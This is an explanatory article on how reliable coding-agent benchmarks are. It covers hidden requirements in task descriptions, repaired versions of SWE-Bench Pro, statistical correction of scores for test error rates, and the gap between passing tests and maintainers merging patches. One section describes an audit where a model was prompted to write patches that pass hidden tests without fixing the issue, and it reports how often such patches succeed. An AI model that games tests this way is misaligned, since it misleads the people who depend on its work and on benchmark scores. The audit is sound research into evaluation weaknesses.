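The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit would have missed any faults there. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

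*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or dropped 480 of them (66%), but in more than half of those 480 the main fault was in the grading programs or the test environment. Unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests were the main fault in 190 tasks, or 26% of the total, which is close to the lower of OpenAI's two figures.

### Requirements that the description omits

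Of those 190 tasks, 141 had tests that enforced a requirement missing from the description. One of these tasks was to write a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, some agents used the name of its folder and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. After the description was changed to say that the `.app` ending should be removed, all five systems tested solved the task, which no earlier system had done.

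A benchmark must hide its tests, but it should still state what the software has to do. *Relic* (2026) gives the example of a program that has to read JSON and CSV files. A hidden test can use any valid JSON file, but it should not require the program to read YAML.

Many cases are less clear, because every description leaves out things that its author expects a competent reader to know. *TestJack* (2026) points out that the fairness of an unstated requirement therefore depends on the reader's background knowledge as well as the text. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a Django task in which the issue reports a crash when a year is out of range. The hidden tests require the fixed code to return the text "0-0-0", which few readers could guess.

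Aggarwal and Hu use a language model to find such tests. The model lists each requirement the tests impose and labels it as stated in the description, established by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, the model must describe a reasonable fix that the tests would reject. However, the model does not see the repository, so it could label a requirement as open when the project's conventions settle it.

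Adding the missing requirements can raise scores considerably. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* compared a model's results before and after such repairs to SWE-Gym. The model passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight on 154 repaired tasks, while its average on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same.

Model graders, like tests, can reject correct patches. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers checked 58 verdicts that a model gave on agents' patches, and they judged five to be wrong. All five were rejections in tasks whose descriptions omitted details of the developers' patch, such as the exact values in a list.

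A missing requirement that affects all agents equally lowers their scores without changing their ranking. Stricter tests can have the same effect, as they did in ProgramBench. But the ranking can change if some agents remember the missing requirement or happen to follow the project developers' habits.

### A repaired benchmark can still be too lenient

The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro expanded the task descriptions to include behaviour that the tests checked, without revealing how the developers had implemented it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, then had to solve the task from the new description. The engineers kept the new description only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

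They also repaired the grader. When an agent edited a data file that the hidden tests also changed, the old grader could not install those tests and counted the patch as a failure. It failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 combined for this reason. On the new version, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of 642 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, a difference well within the margin of error.

These repairs mainly remove errors that lower scores. The engineers found 34 tasks with insufficient tests, but they discarded 33 of them and added a check to only one. One discarded task was to write a cache, and its tests covered only error handling, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed. The audit described in the previous section still found wrong patches that pass, so a score of 99.4% does not prove that 99.4% of the patches are correct.

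### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

The same audit, Shreshth Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, also covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from Astropy and Django. For each task, Rajan gave a model the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and up to 30 lines of the developers' fix, and had it try to write patches that would pass without solving the issue. He then ran each passing patch and the developers' fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results.

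| Attacking model | Tasks where a passing patch behaves differently from the fix | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the paper reported a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered it to 22.4% after finding that, on three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only by submitting what was effectively the developers' fix. The remaining figures may still be too high, since a patch can differ from the fix in ways that don't matter. The right-hand column is a stricter count because a difference on an input from the issue is more likely to be a real fault.

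Neither column is a false positive rate, since an ordinary agent may never try such a patch. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches that the top models submitted on the DeepSWE benchmark. Of these, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a stated requirement. Two models screened those patches, and a stricter model review then confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9% of the 1,344.

According to Rajan, TestJack, which writes new tests for patches that have already passed, refuted 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, far more than the 0.9% in Rajan's audit. The two audits used different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from what they count as wrong, since TestJack's rate is close to Rajan's 40% before the reviews. Rajan regards 0.9% as a lower bound, and no person labelled any of the patches, so the true figure could lie almost anywhere between 0.9% and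 43.5%.

### Stronger tests need testing too

Adding tests to a weak benchmark can make scores too low if the new tests reject correct patches. Rajan had a model write tests to reject the wrong patches on tasks that needed repair. Of the 105 new tests that gave a pass or fail result on the developers' fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. Some used a wrong import path, and one required the opposite of the behavior described in the function's documentation.

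Asking another model whether the tests worked was unreliable. In a run that did not first try the tests on the developers' fix, a model judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, he found that only one was.

Even tests that accept the developers' fix can reject other correct solutions. Wu and colleagues point out that the SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that 53 tasks had tests that depended on behaviour specific to the developers' patch. The team revised or removed these tests before using the set to measure agents.

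### Correcting a score for known errors

If a team knows how often its tests are wrong, it can correct an agent's score with the formula that the first section used to work back from accepted patches to correct ones. The formula follows from the observed pass rate, where *p* is the share of tasks on which the agent's patch is correct:

observed rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

The right-hand side equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p*. Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives:

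true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Suppose the shop is comparing two agents. Agent A passes 60% of the tasks and its rival, agent B, passes 64%.

| | Agent A | Agent B, if the tests treat both alike | Agent B, if the tests accept more of its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
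| Observed pass rate | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Corrected rate | 62.5% | 67.5% | 60% |

Agent A's corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 62.5%. If the tests have the same error rates for both agents, the correction changes both scores but agent B stays ahead. But if the tests accept 25% of agent B's wrong patches, its corrected rate is (0.64 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25), or 60%, and agent A is better.

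Something like this happened on SWE-bench Verified, where the top agent fell to fifth place under Yu and colleagues' stronger tests. If the new tests were fair to all the agents, the original tests had inflated its score more than the scores of the four agents that overtook it.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Like corrected rewards, the corrected score becomes unstable when Youden's index is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. Using one agent's error rates to correct another agent's score also assumes that the verifier has the same error rates on both, which the shop needs to check.

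Measuring the error rates separately for each agent takes many labels. In an experiment outside coding, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the scores of two groups separately, using 48 labelled examples for each. The difference between the groups' scores shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7. Similarly, if the shop measured each of the four error rates on 100 labelled patches, the uncertainty in those rates alone would be about ±9 points, far more than agent A's lead of 2.5.

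When an audit has identified the faulty tasks, it's simpler to leave them out and report a second score on the rest.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Even after test errors are corrected, a project might not accept code that passes. In METR's study, described in the first section, the rate at which maintainers would merge agents' patches was on average 24.2 points below the pass rate on the tests. Without METR's adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

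METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding of faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong, and OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model often failed. METR's 31 patches were also not a random sample, so its check doesn't rule out that the tests wrongly reject a substantial number of patches.

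Maintainers may also rank agents differently. METR estimated how long a person would take to complete tasks that a given model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |

GPT-5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4 on the tests but lower with maintainers, who found more code quality faults in GPT-5's work. These estimates are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks. METR also found that merge rates rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

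### What a score report should disclose

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. He notes that OpenAI published the conclusions of its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so others cannot recalculate scores without the broken tasks. Companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, but did not disclose what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted.

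A useful report would give at least the following:

- **The tasks.** Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified page lists developers who ran 477, 489 or all 500 tasks. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full set.
- **The complete system.** This means the model, its effort setting, the harness and the number of runs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the open model Inkling scored between 84.1% and 91.6% depending on the harness.
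- **Known faults in the tests.** The report should separate tests that reject correct patches from tests that accept wrong ones, name the affected tasks and give a second score without them.
- **The verifier's error rates for this agent.** Readers also need to know who labelled the patches, by what standard and how many there were.
- **Access to the answers.** The report should cover network access, the repository's history and any checks for memorised solutions.
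- **The claim that the score supports.** *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends stating whether a result concerns performance in real use, a ranking of models or a ranking of models with their harnesses, because each has different sources of error.

Such a report might state that agent A passed 300 of 500 tasks in one run without network access, a score of 60% with a 95% interval of 56–64%. An audit found faulty tests in 65 tasks, and the agent passed 273 of the other 435, or 63%. Developers labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong patches from the run, and the tests had accepted 90 of the correct patches and 10 of the wrong ones. Adjusting for these error rates gives a score of 62.5%, with an interval of roughly 55–70%. If the shop knows only that agent B scored 64%, it has no good reason to prefer B.
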